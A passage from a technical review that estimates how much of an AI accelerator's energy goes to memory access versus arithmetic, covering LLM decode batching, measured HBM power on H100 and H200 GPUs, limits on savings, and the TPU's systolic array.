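The rest of the proof uses geometry to limit how many MACs fit in a stretch. Each MAC uses one number from each of the two input matrices and one running sum from the output. If each MAC is a point in a three-dimensional grid, these three numbers are the point's shadows on three walls. A theorem by Loomis and Whitney shows that the number of points is at most the square root of the product of the three shadow areas. Splitting the 3*S* available numbers equally among the walls gives the highest limit, √(*S* × *S* × *S*) = *S*√*S* MACs. The stretch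 therefore needs at least 2*S* reads for *S*√*S* MACs, or 2/√*S* reads per MAC. An earlier proof used stretches of *S* reads and reached a weaker constant of about 1.84 instead of 2.

A simple method comes close to this bound. Suppose the fast memory holds a little over 10,000 numbers. The program keeps a 100 × 100 block of running sums there, reads 100 numbers from a column of the first matrix and 100 from a row of the second, multiplies each column number by each row number, and adds the products to the sums. Those 200 reads are enough for 10,000 MACs. The program then discards the 200 numbers and repeats this with the next column and row, adding to the same sums. Kwasniewski and colleagues constructed a schedule of this type that comes within 0.03% of the bound for a fast memory of 10 MB.

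A 40 MB cache, the size of the L2 in an A100, holds 20 million 16-bit numbers. Since √*S* is about 4,470, the bound is one fetch for every 2,240 MACs. With the H100's energy coefficients, that adds 0.08 pJ to each MAC, about 8% of the arithmetic energy. Fetches would use as much energy as the arithmetic if the fast memory held only 260 KB, roughly what a single H100 core has. For large matrix-matrix products, then, DRAM need not use much energy, and a bigger cache would save little. Quadrupling the 40 MB would halve the traffic and save 0.04 pJ per MAC.

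The same bound applies between any two levels of memory, and traffic inside the chip is harder to avoid. Karfakis and colleagues list 164 KB of SRAM for each A100 core. That holds 82,000 numbers, so a core has to read at least one number from L2 for every 143 MACs, which takes about 0.5 pJ per MAC at the measured energy of an L2 read. HBM traffic at the bound would add only 0.09 pJ per MAC. The arithmetic takes 1.4 pJ per MAC on that chip, so even with a perfect schedule, a noticeable share of the energy goes to data movement, most of it within the chip.

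Fast memory also affects HBM traffic in real programs. Karfakis and colleagues predicted the HBM traffic of 99 A100 runs of prefill, decode and training, and compared the results with the GPU's own counters. The average error was 5.3% when they modelled the L2 cache at its real size and let data stay there between operations, 44% when they assumed an infinitely large L2, and 263% when they assumed no L2.

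The bound assumes matrices so large that no number can stay on the chip throughout the multiplication. When a layer multiplies its weights by only *b* lists of activations, the chip still has to fetch each weight at least once, so it needs at least about 1/*b* fetches per MAC. A 40 MB cache becomes the tighter limit only at about 2,200 lists. A language model generating text rarely processes that many together, so the number of lists, not the size of the cache, determines how much energy it spends fetching weights.

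### The reference case

With the H100's coefficients, reading the 70 billion weights for a single request takes 13.1 J per token, and the arithmetic takes 0.07 J. In a batch of *B* requests, each fetched weight is used in *B* MACs, so reading the weights takes 13.1/*B* joules per token, which equals the arithmetic energy at a batch size of 180.

Reading the KV cache adds a term that batching does not reduce, because each request has its own cache. With 4,000 tokens of context, generating each new token requires reading 1.3 GB from the cache, which takes 0.12 J. The next table adds up the three terms for that context length.

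| Batch size | Reading weights (J per token) | Reading the KV cache | Arithmetic | Total | Share for DRAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 13.08 | 0.12 | 0.07 | 13.28 | 99% |
| 8 | 1.64 | 0.12 | 0.07 | 1.83 | 96% |
| 32 | 0.41 | 0.12 | 0.07 | 0.60 | 88% |
| 180 | 0.07 | 0.12 | 0.07 | 0.27 | 73% |
| 1,000 | 0.01 | 0.12 | 0.07 | 0.21 | 65% |

At this context length, DRAM access uses more energy than arithmetic at any batch size. Arithmetic could use more only if the context were shorter than about 2,400 tokens, and at 1,000 tokens, only with a batch larger than 300.

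Llama 3 70B reuses each number in its KV cache a little, because its 64 query heads share 8 key-value heads. Each cached number takes part in eight MACs, which gives 8 FLOPs per byte at any batch size, far below the break-even point of 180. The arithmetic on the cache, which the table leaves out, uses about 4% as much energy as reading the cache.

In *The Token-Energy Law of LLM Decode*, Niu, Sencer and colleagues (2026) also calculate the bytes per token as the weights divided by the batch size, plus the cache entries for each token of history. They tested this sum against the memory counters of two recent NVIDIA GPUs, using three models of 7 to 14 billion parameters, batches of 4 to 32 and contexts of about 4,000 to 16,000 tokens. On the first GPU, the measured HBM reads differed from the sum by less than 0.2% on average, so the on-chip caches saved almost no weight or KV traffic from one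 token to the next.

By the same sum, the KV cache exceeds the weights in the reference model at a batch of about 107 requests with 4,000 tokens of context, or just over three with 128,000. *HiKV* (2026) reports a similar shift for the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 with long contexts. The KV cache's share of memory traffic, estimated with a modelling tool, rose from about 20% for one request to over 90% for a batch of 64.

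The number of bytes moved is thus more certain than the energy per byte. *Rethinking KV Caching for LLM Decode* (2026) reports board energy for the attention step of OPT-175B, a Meta model with 175 billion parameters, at 32,000 tokens of context. The A100, H200 and B200 all used about 5.8 microjoules per layer for each earlier token. An OPT-175B layer stores 49,152 bytes per token, so that is roughly 15 pJ per bit, a quarter more than the H100 coefficient. This figure includes the energy used by whatever else the board was doing at the time.

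Niu and colleagues fitted measured energy to weight bytes, KV bytes and time, and found about 0.12 J per GB (15 pJ per bit) for weights and 0.18 to 0.19 J per GB (23 to 24 pJ per bit) for the KV cache. A fit like this can count other energy as memory energy, including that of the arithmetic on those bytes. *Re-Reading Is Not Free* (2026) calculates 26.1 pJ per bit for an H100 that draws its full 700 W while streaming at peak bandwidth, which attributes all of the board's power to memory. All of these figures exceed the reference case's coefficient of 11.68 pJ per bit, so that coefficient is more likely to understate the energy of serving a byte than to overstate it.

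Vartziotis and colleagues, who use the same H100 coefficients, nevertheless conclude that arithmetic takes most of the energy for most of the models they consider, given prompts and answers of 500 tokens each. Two of their assumptions account for much of the difference. They count six FLOPs per weight per token, the usual figure for training, which includes a backward pass, but generating text needs only two. They also multiply the weight traffic by a fitted factor, which is 0.10 for a model with 24 billion parameters. An H100 can hold well under 1% of such a model on the chip, so only batching could cut the traffic that far. Their result may therefore describe a busy server reasonably well, but not a GPU that answers one request at a time.

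### Rooflines on the H200

A roofline chart plots a program's speed against its arithmetic intensity. Speed first rises with intensity, because memory delivers bytes at a fixed rate, then levels off at the peak speed of the arithmetic units. The intensity at which it levels off is called the time balance.

In *The Illusion of Power Capping in LLM Decode*, Ma, Afzal and colleagues (2026) drew such charts for an H200, whose faster memory moves the corner to 206 FLOPs per byte. They ran five models of about 4 billion parameters each and counted the operations and DRAM bytes for each type of computation. In prefill, the matrix multiplications reached the flat roof. In decode with one request, they were far down the slope at about 8 FLOPs per byte, of which only 1 was useful work.

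The difference comes from padding. Tensor cores multiply blocks of a fixed width, so when a batch is too narrow to fill a block, zeros fill the rest. On the H200, the blocks were eight columns wide. Karfakis and colleagues found more padding on an A100, where a small Llama model generating text performed up to 64 times as many FLOPs as it needed. A FLOP on padded zeros uses less energy than an ordinary one, but padding and its SRAM traffic together reached 20.5% of the dynamic energy. In the reference case on an A100, 64-fold padding would add over 3 J per token, compared with about 15 J for reading the weights. At a batch of one, arithmetic can therefore use many times the ideal 0.07 J, and DRAM's share of the energy can be lower than the 99% in the table.

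Larger batches remove this waste and share each read of the weights among more tokens. Ma and colleagues found that going from one request to 32 cut energy per token by more than 20 times for answers of about 1,000 tokens, close to the factor of 22 in the table. The match is partly luck, because their GPU was idle between operations more than half the time, and batching also spreads the energy used during that idle time over more tokens. Niu and colleagues measured a much smaller gain of 33% to 47%, but they only raised the batch from 6 to 12 or from 12 to 28, and their contexts of 6,000 tokens or more gave the KV cache a larger share.

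### What limits the batch

Larger batches save energy, but memory capacity usually keeps operators from running several hundred requests at once. Two H100s have 160 GB of memory, and the reference model's weights take up 140 GB. The remaining 20 GB holds the KV caches of 15 requests with 4,000 tokens each. At that batch size, reading the weights still takes 0.87 J per token, twelve times as much as the arithmetic. A batch of 180 such requests would need 376 GB, or five H100s. Yang and Armour describe the same limit, with energy per token falling as more requests run together until the KV cache has no room to grow.

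Long contexts further reduce the number of requests that GPUs can serve at once. A request with 128,000 tokens needs about 42 GB of cache, so two H100s cannot serve even one, and eight can serve 11. Reading that much cache takes 3.9 J for each new token, and this energy cannot be split between requests because each one reads its own cache. At these lengths, the way to save energy is to make the cache smaller, for example by storing its numbers in fewer bits.

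Response time also limits how many requests the GPUs can serve at once. If each user is to get 100 tokens a second, every decode step must finish in 10 milliseconds, during which five H100s can read at most 168 GB. The weights account for 140 GB, which leaves time to read the caches of 20 requests with 4,000 tokens each. The GPUs have room for 198 such requests, but reading all their caches and the weights would take 24 milliseconds, and each user would get 42 tokens a second. Reading the weights takes 0.65 J per token with 20 requests and 0.07 J with 198, so faster responses use more energy per token on the same model and chips.

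Memory capacity can matter more than energy per bit. In simulations by Karfakis and colleagues, a GPU with 128 GB of board-mounted GDDR7 had the same bandwidth as one with 40 GB of HBM but used 1.4 times as much energy per bit. When each user received more than 20 tokens a second, HBM was 12% to 15% more efficient because both systems ran the same small batches. Between 6 and 20 tokens a second, the GDDR7 system could run larger batches and produced up to 2.3 times as many tokens per joule. Nobody has built these chips, but the mechanism is the same division by batch size as in the reference case.

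### Prefill, mixture-of-experts models and training

Prefill reuses each weight it reads across all the tokens in the prompt, so longer prompts need less energy per token for reading weights. For a single request with a 1,000-token prompt, reading the weights takes 0.013 J per prompt token, compared with 0.07 J for arithmetic. For prompts shorter than about 180 tokens, reading the weights takes more energy than the arithmetic, unless the server processes several prompts together.

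*HAWK* (Park, Lee and colleagues, 2026) compared prefill and decode on A100s running a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. In one typical operation, the tensor cores were busy up to 93% of the time in prefill, and the DRAM up to 19%. In decode, the tensor cores were busy up to 36% of the time, even with 32 requests in the batch, and the DRAM up to 64%.

On these figures, an output token should take about 150 times as much energy as a prompt token when the server handles one request with a 1,000-token prompt. *Seeing is Free, Speaking is Not* (Zhan, Shen and colleagues, 2026) found smaller ratios, from 11 to 39, for five small models that take images as well as text, running on a laptop GPU. Each model's average power hardly changed from one input to another, so the energy ratio closely matched the ratio of time per token. Much of a laptop's power does not depend on how many bytes the GPU fetches,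 which narrows the gap between output and prompt tokens.

Mixture-of-experts models read less data per token but also reuse it less. They divide a large part of each layer into many small networks called experts, and a router sends each token to only a few of them. Qwen3-235B-A22B has 235 billion weights but uses about 22 billion for any one token. At 16 bits per weight, a single request reads 44 GB per token, which takes about 4 J, compared with 44 J for a dense model of the same total size.

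In a batch, however, the router sends different tokens to different experts. Suppose a layer has 128 experts and each token uses eight, so a batch of 32 tokens requires 256 selections. If the selections are random, they fall on about 112 different experts. The chip then reads nearly the whole layer but uses each expert's weights only 2.3 times on average, compared with 32 times in a dense layer. For the expert weights to reach 180 MACs per fetch, the batch would need about 2,900 requests. Niu and colleagues therefore warn against dividing the weights a token activates by the batch size, and say the calculation has to follow the router's choices. A mixture-of-experts model can still use less energy per token than a dense model of the same total size, but a larger share of that energy goes to memory.

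Training is at the other extreme. The model processes whole sequences of thousands of tokens at once, so the cache bound applies instead of the batch size, and a good schedule can keep the energy of DRAM traffic for weights to around a tenth of the arithmetic energy or less. Training does need a lot of memory capacity, because the chip has to keep activations from the forward pass until the backward pass uses them. When they do not fit, software discards some and recomputes them later, which saves memory but adds arithmetic. Karfakis and colleagues simulated a 70-billion-parameter Llama model training on 64 A100s. Doubling each GPU's memory capacity saved 28% of the energy, mainly because the software no longer had to recompute activations or split each layer across as many GPUs. With the software settings unchanged, no hardware upgrade they tried saved more than 6%.

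In the same simulator, decode gained less from a cache than training did. Karfakis and colleagues searched 726 designs for a chip with DRAM stacked directly on the processor, where each fetch takes less energy. The best design for decode had no L2 cache, because text generation reuses little of what it fetches. The best design for training kept a quarter of the usual L2, since removing it would have raised DRAM traffic 2.6 times.

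## What share of the energy memory takes in measured systems

In the reference case, DRAM takes 88% to 99% of the energy at batches of up to 32, but that calculation counts only DRAM reads and arithmetic. A real chip also uses energy in its caches, internal wiring and control logic, and it draws static power, so DRAM's share of the total must be smaller. How much smaller depends on the workload and on how much of the path from the DRAM cell to the arithmetic unit one counts as memory.

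### Early breakdowns

Eyeriss, a research chip from MIT, ran convolutional networks, which recognise images by sliding small tables of weights across a picture. Each weight in a convolutional layer takes part in a very large number of MACs per picture. The last few layers of these networks are usually fully connected and use each weight once per picture, much as a language model does in decode.

*Eyeriss* (Chen, Emer and Sze, 2016) breaks down the energy used by AlexNet, an early image-recognition network, by layer type. The researchers counted every read and write and multiplied the counts by the energy per access in a 65-nanometre process. In the convolutional layers, which used about 80% of the total, most of the energy went to the small register files beside the arithmetic units. In the fully connected layers, most of it went to DRAM. DRAM therefore did not account for most of the network's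 energy.

The later journal paper, also called *Eyeriss*, reports that the finished chip processed AlexNet's convolutional layers at 35 images a second and 278 milliwatts, with 0.0029 DRAM accesses per MAC, or one for every 345 MACs. Those layers need about 666 million MACs per image, so the chip used about 12 pJ per MAC. At Horowitz's 20 to 40 pJ per bit, the DRAM accesses would add 1 to 2 pJ per MAC, or 7% to 14% of the combined total.

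The most quoted early figure comes from a study of consumer devices, *Google Workloads for Consumer Devices* (Boroumand et al., 2018), which attributed an average of 62.7% of total system energy to data movement. This includes movement through caches and on-chip connections as well as DRAM. The study covered the Chrome browser, video playback, video capture and TensorFlow Mobile, and only the last of these runs neural networks. The figure comes from a model that combines event counts from the processor with an estimated energy for each event.

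Other studies of small devices found different shares. Pandiyan (2014) examined phones in *Data Movement Energy Characterization of Emerging Smartphone Workloads for Mobile Platforms*, and related work by Pandiyan and Carole-Jean Wu found that data movement used 28% to 40% of the device's power. The share was higher in programs that often miss the cache, such as high-definition video. Boroumand, Ghose and colleagues (2021), in *Google Neural Network Models for Edge Devices*, ran 24 of Google's networks on a commercial Edge TPU, a small accelerator for such devices, and also found that the memory system was a large bottleneck for energy and speed.

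### What a GPU's memory sensor shows

NVIDIA's nvidia-smi tool reports the power of the whole GPU board and, on recent models, the power of the memory separately. Olgun and colleagues took readings on three H200s while a test program read from HBM at 4.52 TB a second, 94% of the peak. The memory drew up to 248 W on average. This is 35% of the board's 700 W limit, but a board that mostly reads memory may draw less than its limit, so the share of actual power was probably higher. Estimates from their power model, which they built from the HBM2 measurements and scaled up to HBM3E, were within 5.3% of the sensor readings.

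Ujeniya, Eitzinger and colleagues (2026), in *Architectural Trade-offs in the Energy-Efficient Era*, recorded total and memory power together on H100s and H200s. One test multiplied large matrices of 64-bit numbers, which keeps the arithmetic units busy. The other, the Schönauer triad, streamed 80 GB of data through memory and did very little arithmetic.

| Test | GPU | Whole board (W) | HBM (W) | HBM share |
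|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matrix multiplication | H100 | 700 | 100–110 | 15% |
| Streaming | H100 | 350 | 125 | 36% |
| Streaming | H200 | 550 | 220 | 40% |

The H100's memory drew almost as much power during matrix multiplication as during streaming. Its share of the board's power was lower during matrix multiplication mainly because the rest of the chip drew much more. Even in a program that does little except read and write memory, the DRAM stacks took well under half of the board's power.

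The sensor's memory reading covers only the stack, however, and the memory controllers and L2 cache count as part of the processor. The H100 coefficient of 11.68 pJ per bit includes their energy. The H100s in this test were a 94 GB version with a peak memory bandwidth of 2.41 TB a second. At that rate, the coefficient gives 225 W, or 64% of the board's power. DRAM access therefore takes either a third or two thirds of the power in the same test, depending on whether one includes the processor's side of each access.

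Two details of the test raised the measured values. Ujeniya and colleagues filled the memory with random data to make as many wires as possible switch, and power differed by up to 100 W between random and constant data. One of their H200s also drew about 10% more memory power than the others at every setting.

### Where the rest of the power goes

No sensor measures how power is divided on the processor's side, so engineers have to estimate the split. Yu, Ye and colleagues (2026) did so in *AMMA* for an H100 running the attention layers of Qwen3-235B, one request at a time and with long contexts. The board drew 693 W on average, 1% below its limit, while over 90% of the HBM bandwidth was in use and the arithmetic units were under 5% busy. They measured total power with NVIDIA's management library and estimated the split partly with CACTI, a program that estimates the energy of memory arrays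 from their size and manufacturing process.

| Part of the H100 | Power (W) | Share of 693 W |
|---|---|---|
| Static power | 125 | 18% |
| HBM | under 200 | under 29% |
| L2 cache | 130 | 19% |
| On-chip network and non-arithmetic logic in the cores | about 240 | 35% |

Only the total was measured directly. The last two rows add up to about 370 W, the remainder after subtracting static power and HBM from the total. The narrow claim fails here because HBM takes less than a third of the power. The broad claim probably holds, but the breakdown can't confirm it because the last row combines wires that carry data with logic that schedules instructions. Data movement takes at most about 48% of the total if none of that row is data movement, and about 82% if all of it is.

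The L2 cache uses 130 W, although it held the requested data only about 13% of the time at a batch size of 16 and less than 1% of the time for longer sequences. All data from HBM still passes through it.

Streaming data from HBM cannot alone explain the attention program's draw of 693 W. At the standard H100's full bandwidth of 3.35 TB a second, the coefficient of 11.68 pJ per bit gives 313 W, and static power raises this to about 440 W. The remaining 250 W or so presumably goes to copying data between cores, rereading tiles from SRAM and padding narrow matrices with zeros. Padding took up to 20.5% of dynamic energy in the small-batch runs of Karfakis and colleagues, but it does not lengthen the running time when HBM is the bottleneck. Some of their A100 runs with running times within 10% of each other differed by up to 6.6 times in energy per GPU.

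Energy breakdowns that rely on models need some caution. In *Wattchmen*, Tran, Maiterth and colleagues (2026) tested AccelWattch, a leading GPU power model, on the type of GPU it was built for, but in a different data centre. Its average error was 32%, twice what its developers had reported. When they tried to recalibrate it for water-cooled GPUs, the procedure failed to converge and assigned zero power to the data caches. Their own method runs 90 small test programs and solves for the energy of 90 instructions at once. Its average error was 14% on the first GPU and 12% on the H100. These are all errors in the total, so they do not show how accurately a model divides that total among the GPU's parts.

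### Prefill, decode and static power

NVIDIA's GPUs draw much less power in decode, where DRAM is the bottleneck, than in prefill, which suggests that DRAM access does not dominate their power use. In *The xPU-athalon*, Golden, Wu and colleagues (2026) recorded power while several accelerators ran a Llama model with 8 billion parameters. In prefill, all of them drew 75% to 100% of their thermal design power (TDP), the maximum their cooling is meant to handle. In decode, NVIDIA's A100 and H100 fell to 50–60%, while SambaNova's chip drew 75%, AMD's MI300X 80% and Cerebras's wafer-sized chip 100%.

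Golden and colleagues suggest that the platforms with high decode power may use more energy to move data. DRAM need not be the reason, because the Cerebras chip keeps the model in SRAM. Its idle power is already 80% of TDP, so decoding adds little. The readings also cover different equipment, because the team used the GPUs' own sensors but measured Cerebras and SambaNova at the rack's power distribution units, which include everything else plugged into them.

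Adiletta and colleagues measured a system close to the reference case, a 70-billion-parameter Llama model with 8-bit weights running on four H100s in batches of 32 requests. The GPUs drew 90% of TDP in prefill but only 34% in decode, where they used 32% of their peak memory bandwidth. They attribute the low bandwidth use to the overhead of launching many small programs on the GPU, delays in reaching memory and slow sharing of data between cores. In isolated tests, the H100 reached its full bandwidth only when a program worked on more than about 1 GB at once, which is far larger than a typical weight matrix.

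These figures allow a rough power budget. The next table compares that system with Yang and Armour's test, in which eight H100s served one request at a time at 33 J per token. The table uses the 11.68 pJ coefficient for HBM access and Yu and colleagues' 125 W for static power.

| Watts per H100 in decode | Four GPUs, batch of 32 | Eight GPUs, batch of 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Measured total | 238 | 400 |
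| HBM access, including the GPU's overhead | 100 (42%) | 159 (40%) |
| Static power | 125 (53%) | 125 (31%) |
| Everything else | 13 (5%) | 116 (29%) |

The 13 W in the first column is too little for the SRAM traffic and arithmetic of 32 requests, so at least one of the estimates above it must be too high. Still, HBM access is estimated at around 40% of the total in both columns, and static power is higher than HBM power in the batched system. The HBM row would fall to about a quarter of the total if it included only the DRAM stacks.

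A GPU draws static power for as long as it runs, so waiting wastes energy whatever the cause. Chung and colleagues describe a GPU that uses only 60% of its arithmetic units during a job but draws full static power throughout. They consider this a main reason why better utilization can cut energy per token by a factor of three to five. The cause of the waiting may lie outside the GPU. With models that take images or video, the server's CPU prepared the input too slowly, which left the GPU partly idle even though it had memory to spare.

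More memory capacity can also raise utilization. For GPT-OSS 120B, one H100 had room for a batch of only 64 requests, while two could run 2,048. Two GPUs draw twice the static power, but their lowest energy per token was 68% below the single GPU's.

The best evidence against the narrow claim may be Chung and colleagues' comparison of 16-bit and 8-bit weights. Switching to 8 bits halves the bytes the GPU reads for the weights, so it should save a lot of energy if DRAM dominates, particularly at small batches. At batches of 8 to 16, the 8-bit version used more energy in all seven comparisons, by a median of 30%, but at batches of 65 to 256 it used less in 11 of 12, with a median saving of 11%. Chung and colleagues attribute the higher energy use to extra operations that convert between number formats and to poor utilization. Software can improve on these results. Niu, Zhang and colleagues (2025),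 in *TokenPowerBench*, measured savings of about 30% from 8-bit weights in Llama 3 405B, where both memory traffic and the energy of arithmetic fell.

### Checking the price list against a real server

The previous sections estimated energy by multiplying bytes and operations by an energy for each, and this method can be compared with a measurement on a busy server. Chung and colleagues ran Qwen 3 32B, a model with 32 billion weights, on one B200, the GPU generation after the H200. Serving ordinary conversations with a batch of 128 used 0.209 J per token.

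At 16 bits per weight, the model occupies 64 GB, so each token's share of a pass over the weights is 0.5 GB. The KV cache stores 64 layers × 8 heads × 128 numbers × 2 × 2 bytes, or 262,144 bytes per token of context. The answers averaged 627 tokens, so an average context of 500 tokens, including the prompt, seems reasonable. The estimate uses H100 energies for HBM and arithmetic and A100 energies for SRAM, because no comparable set exists for the B200. Static power is assumed to be a third of the measured total, because Golden and colleagues found that NVIDIA's GPUs idle at about 20% of TDP and decode at up to 60%.

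| Part of the estimate | J per token |
|---|---|
| Reading the weights from HBM | 0.047 |
| Reading the KV cache from HBM | 0.012 |
| Moving both once through L2 and the cores' SRAM | 0.032 |
| Arithmetic | 0.033 |
| Static power | 0.070 |
| **Sum** | **0.194** |
| **Measured** | **0.209** |

HBM reads and arithmetic alone total 0.092 J, less than half of the measured energy. The full sum is close to the measurement partly because two errors happen to offset each other. The figures probably overstate a newer GPU's energy per operation, but the sum leaves out the repeated SRAM reads that real programs make.

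Comparing Chung and colleagues' settings gives a better test of the estimates, since most of the uncertain terms cancel. Raising the batch size from 128 to 512 cut the energy per token from 0.209 to 0.151 J, a saving of 0.058 J. Each token's share of the weight reads falls by 0.375 GB, which should save 0.035 J in HBM and 0.019 J in SRAM, or 0.054 J in total. When the same model answered difficult science questions at a batch size of 128, its responses averaged 7,035 tokens and the energy per token rose to 0.312 J, an increase of 0.103 J. The context was about 3,200 tokens longer on average, and the extra KV reads should take 0.08 J in HBM, or 0.12 J including SRAM.

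Per-operation energy figures explain differences between workloads well, but they explain total energy poorly unless they include static power and on-chip traffic. By these estimates, HBM access took about 28% of the energy for conversations at a batch of 128, 16% at a batch of 512 and 44% for long answers. For conversations at a batch of 128, data movement took about 44% when on-chip traffic was included. Memory was the largest single use of energy in that case, but neither memory access nor data movement as a whole clearly dominated.

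### Where the popular figures come from

In Horowitz's table, reading 16 bits from DRAM takes 300 to 600 times as much energy as a 16-bit multiplication. On an H100, the ratio is about 180 per MAC. Articles about AI hardware often give a ratio of a thousand, which can be reached by dividing the energy of a 64-bit DRAM read in Horowitz's table (1,300 to 2,600 pJ) by that of a single 16-bit multiplication (1.1 pJ). None of these ratios accounts for data reuse, which let Eyeriss do 345 MACs per DRAM access in convolutional layers.

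Figures of about 90% measure different things in different sources. Niu, Zhang and colleagues write that inference accounts for more than 90% of the power consumption of language models, which compares running models with training them and does not concern memory. They credit a 2019 Amazon Web Services presentation about Inferentia, its inference chip. Yu and colleagues report that HBM used over 90% of its bandwidth in a test where it drew under 29% of the power. The reference case does give DRAM about 90% of the energy at a batch of 32, but only because it counts just DRAM and arithmetic.

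Boroumand et al.'s 62.7% is a share of a whole system's energy, so it is closest to the figure people usually want. But it covers browsers and video on pre-2018 consumer devices, so it is not evidence about a GPU running a language model.

### The ceiling on savings

The share matters because it limits what a new memory design can save. Suppose that a part of the system takes a fraction *f* of the energy, and a new design divides that part's energy by *r*. The rest, 1 − *f*, stays the same, so the energy falls to (1 − *f*) + *f*/*r* of its old value, and the system becomes more efficient by a factor of

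1 / ((1 − *f*) + *f*/*r*)

This is Amdahl's law, which computer architects normally use for speed, applied to energy. Even if the new design's part uses no energy, total energy cannot fall by more than a factor of 1/(1 − *f*).

| Share that the design attacks | Energy halved | Energy cut tenfold | Energy cut to zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.15 (HBM in matrix multiplication on an H100) | 1.08 | 1.16 | 1.18 |
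| 0.35 (HBM in streaming, roughly) | 1.21 | 1.46 | 1.54 |
| 0.63 (all data movement on consumer devices) | 1.46 | 2.31 | 2.70 |
| 0.82 (upper estimate for data movement in H100 attention) | 1.69 | 3.82 | 5.56 |

With *f* = 0.35, a memory that used no energy at all would make the GPU only about 1.5 times as efficient. Cutting memory energy tenfold achieves most of that gain, so further cuts add little. Much larger gains also require reducing on-chip traffic, control logic or static power. Boroumand et al. estimated that moving simple functions into memory would cut total system energy by 55.4% on average, which is possible only because data movement used such a large share of the energy in their workloads.

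The formula holds the remaining energy constant, but faster memory shortens the job and so reduces static energy. In Yang and Armour's test, HBM access took about 40% of the energy and static power 31%. Cutting HBM access energy to a third, at the same speed, would make the GPUs 1.4 times as efficient. If the new memory also made decoding three times as fast, static energy per token would fall to a third too, and the GPUs would be 1.9 times as efficient.

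The maximum gain is smaller for a whole server. Niu, Zhang and colleagues found that GPUs typically account for over 60% of a server's energy, with processors, main memory, fans and other parts using the rest. If HBM takes 35% of the GPUs' energy and the GPUs take 60% of the server's, *f* is 0.21, and memory that used no energy would make the server no more than 1.27 times as efficient.

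## Reusing data and keeping models in on-chip memory

A digital chip can use less energy on memory access without any new kind of device. It can use each number more often before discarding it, store numbers in fewer bits, or keep the whole model in SRAM so that it never reads weights from DRAM. Google's first TPU, deployed in its data centres in 2015, is the best-documented example of reuse.

### A systolic array, step by step

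In an ordinary processor, each MAC reads its inputs from registers or SRAM and writes the running sum back. A systolic array arranges the multipliers in a grid, and each cell passes its data directly to its neighbours every clock cycle.

The two-input layer's weight table has 2 and 1 in the top row and 3 and 4 in the bottom row. The chip first loads these weights into a 2 × 2 grid with one column of cells per output, so the left column holds 2 above 1 and the right column holds 3 above 4. The input lists are (5, 6) and (1, 2). The first number of each list enters the top row from the left, and the second enters the bottom row one tick later. Activations move right and running sums move down.

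| Tick | Top left (weight 2) | Bottom left (weight 1) | Top right (weight 3) | Bottom right (weight 4) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 × 5 = 10 | | | |
| 2 | 2 × 1 = 2 | 10 + 1 × 6 = 16 | 3 × 5 = 15 | |
| 3 | | 2 + 1 × 2 = 4 | 3 × 1 = 3 | 15 + 4 × 6 = 39 |
| 4 | | | | 3 + 4 × 2 = 11 |

The outputs leave at the bottom, 16 and 39 for the first list and 4 and 11 for the second. Two cells used each activation, but the chip read it from memory only once, and it never wrote a partial sum to memory. *Analyzing and Mitigating the Impact of Permanent Faults on a Systolic Array* (2018) gives the time for an *N* × *N* grid and *b* input lists as 2*N* + *b* ticks. The 2*N* ticks of filling and draining can overlap with the blocks of work before and after, so a busy array needs only about *b* ticks.

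*In-Datacenter Performance Analysis of a Tensor Processing Unit* (Jouppi, Young and colleagues, 2017) describes the TPU's 256 × 256 array. In each clock cycle, the array takes in 256 activations, performs 65,536 MACs and outputs 256 sums, so each activation read supplies 256 MACs. In Horowitz's table, reading a byte from a 1 MB cache takes about 12.5 pJ. Spread over 256 MACs, this is about 0.05 pJ per MAC, close to the energy of an 8-bit addition. Jouppi (2025) says in *Architectures for the AI Era* that the array reuses fetched data more than 100 times and cuts the energy overhead per operation more than tenfold.

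The TPU's array reduces DRAM reads only when it reuses each set of weights for many inputs. Its DRAM delivers 34 GB a second, so loading a full 64 KB grid of 8-bit weights takes about 1,350 clock cycles. To stay busy while the next grid loads, the array has to run about 1,350 input vectors through the current one. Google's convolutional networks used each weight 1,750 to 2,888 times per fetch, but its other networks used each one only 64 to 200 times. Memory bandwidth limited four of the six networks that Jouppi and colleagues tested.

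The need for fast responses kept batches small. The Hot Chips talk *In-Data Center Performance Analysis of a Tensor Processing Unit* (2017) reports that the most common network had a response time of 7 milliseconds with a batch of 200 and 10 milliseconds with a batch of 250. It also reports a calculation that giving the TPU the faster memory of a GPU of its day would have tripled its achieved speed.

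A language model generating text for one user is the worst case for data reuse. Each weight is used in only one multiply-accumulate operation (MAC) per token, so the array would compute for one clock cycle and then wait more than a thousand cycles for the next weights.

### Which numbers stay in place

The TPU uses a weight-stationary dataflow, in which weights stay in their cells while activations and running sums move. An output-stationary array keeps the sums in the cells and moves weights and activations past them. *A Computational Model for Tensor Core Units* (2019) describes NVIDIA's tensor cores as moving both input matrices through the array, which implies that the sums stay in place. Unlike a tensor core, a TPU can therefore run any number of input lists through one set of weights.

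The choice determines how many times the array uses each number that crosses its edge. The table is for a 256 × 256 array, a layer 8,192 numbers wide, and *b* input lists.

| What stays in the cells | MACs per weight loaded | MACs per activation read | Products per sum written out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | *b* | 256 | 256 |
| Running sums | *b*, up to 256 | 256 | 8,192 |

Sums are also the widest numbers in the array. Adding 256 products of 16 bits can take 24 bits, so a weight-stationary cell passes on up to 32 bits per tick (an 8-bit activation and a 24-bit sum), while an output-stationary cell passes on 16. Keeping the weights in place is better when *b* is large, but with a single input list, both arrangements do one MAC per weight.

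Eyeriss used a mixed scheme called row-stationary, in which each cell keeps a row of weights in its own registers and builds up a row of sums there. This replaces reads of large memories with reads of small ones, which helps explain why register files used most of the energy in its convolutional layers.

Real layers are much larger than the array, so software cuts the weight matrix into tiles. A layer with 8,192 inputs and 8,192 outputs has 1,024 tiles of 256 × 256 weights, and each group of 256 outputs depends on 32 of them. The TPU loads the first tile, runs all the input lists through it and stores the partial sums in accumulators, a 4 MB memory below the array. It then loads the second tile and adds its results to the same sums. After 32 tiles, the 256 outputs are complete for every list.

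The accumulators can hold 4,096 lists. Jouppi and colleagues chose this size by rounding 1,350 up to 2,048, then doubling it so that the array can fill one half while the chip empties the other. The activations for 2,048 lists take up 17 MB, which fits in the TPU's 24 MB buffer, so the chip can reread them for each group of outputs without reading DRAM. A good tiling can bring DRAM traffic close to the lower bound for a given cache, but only if enough lists share each tile.

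### Fewer bits per number

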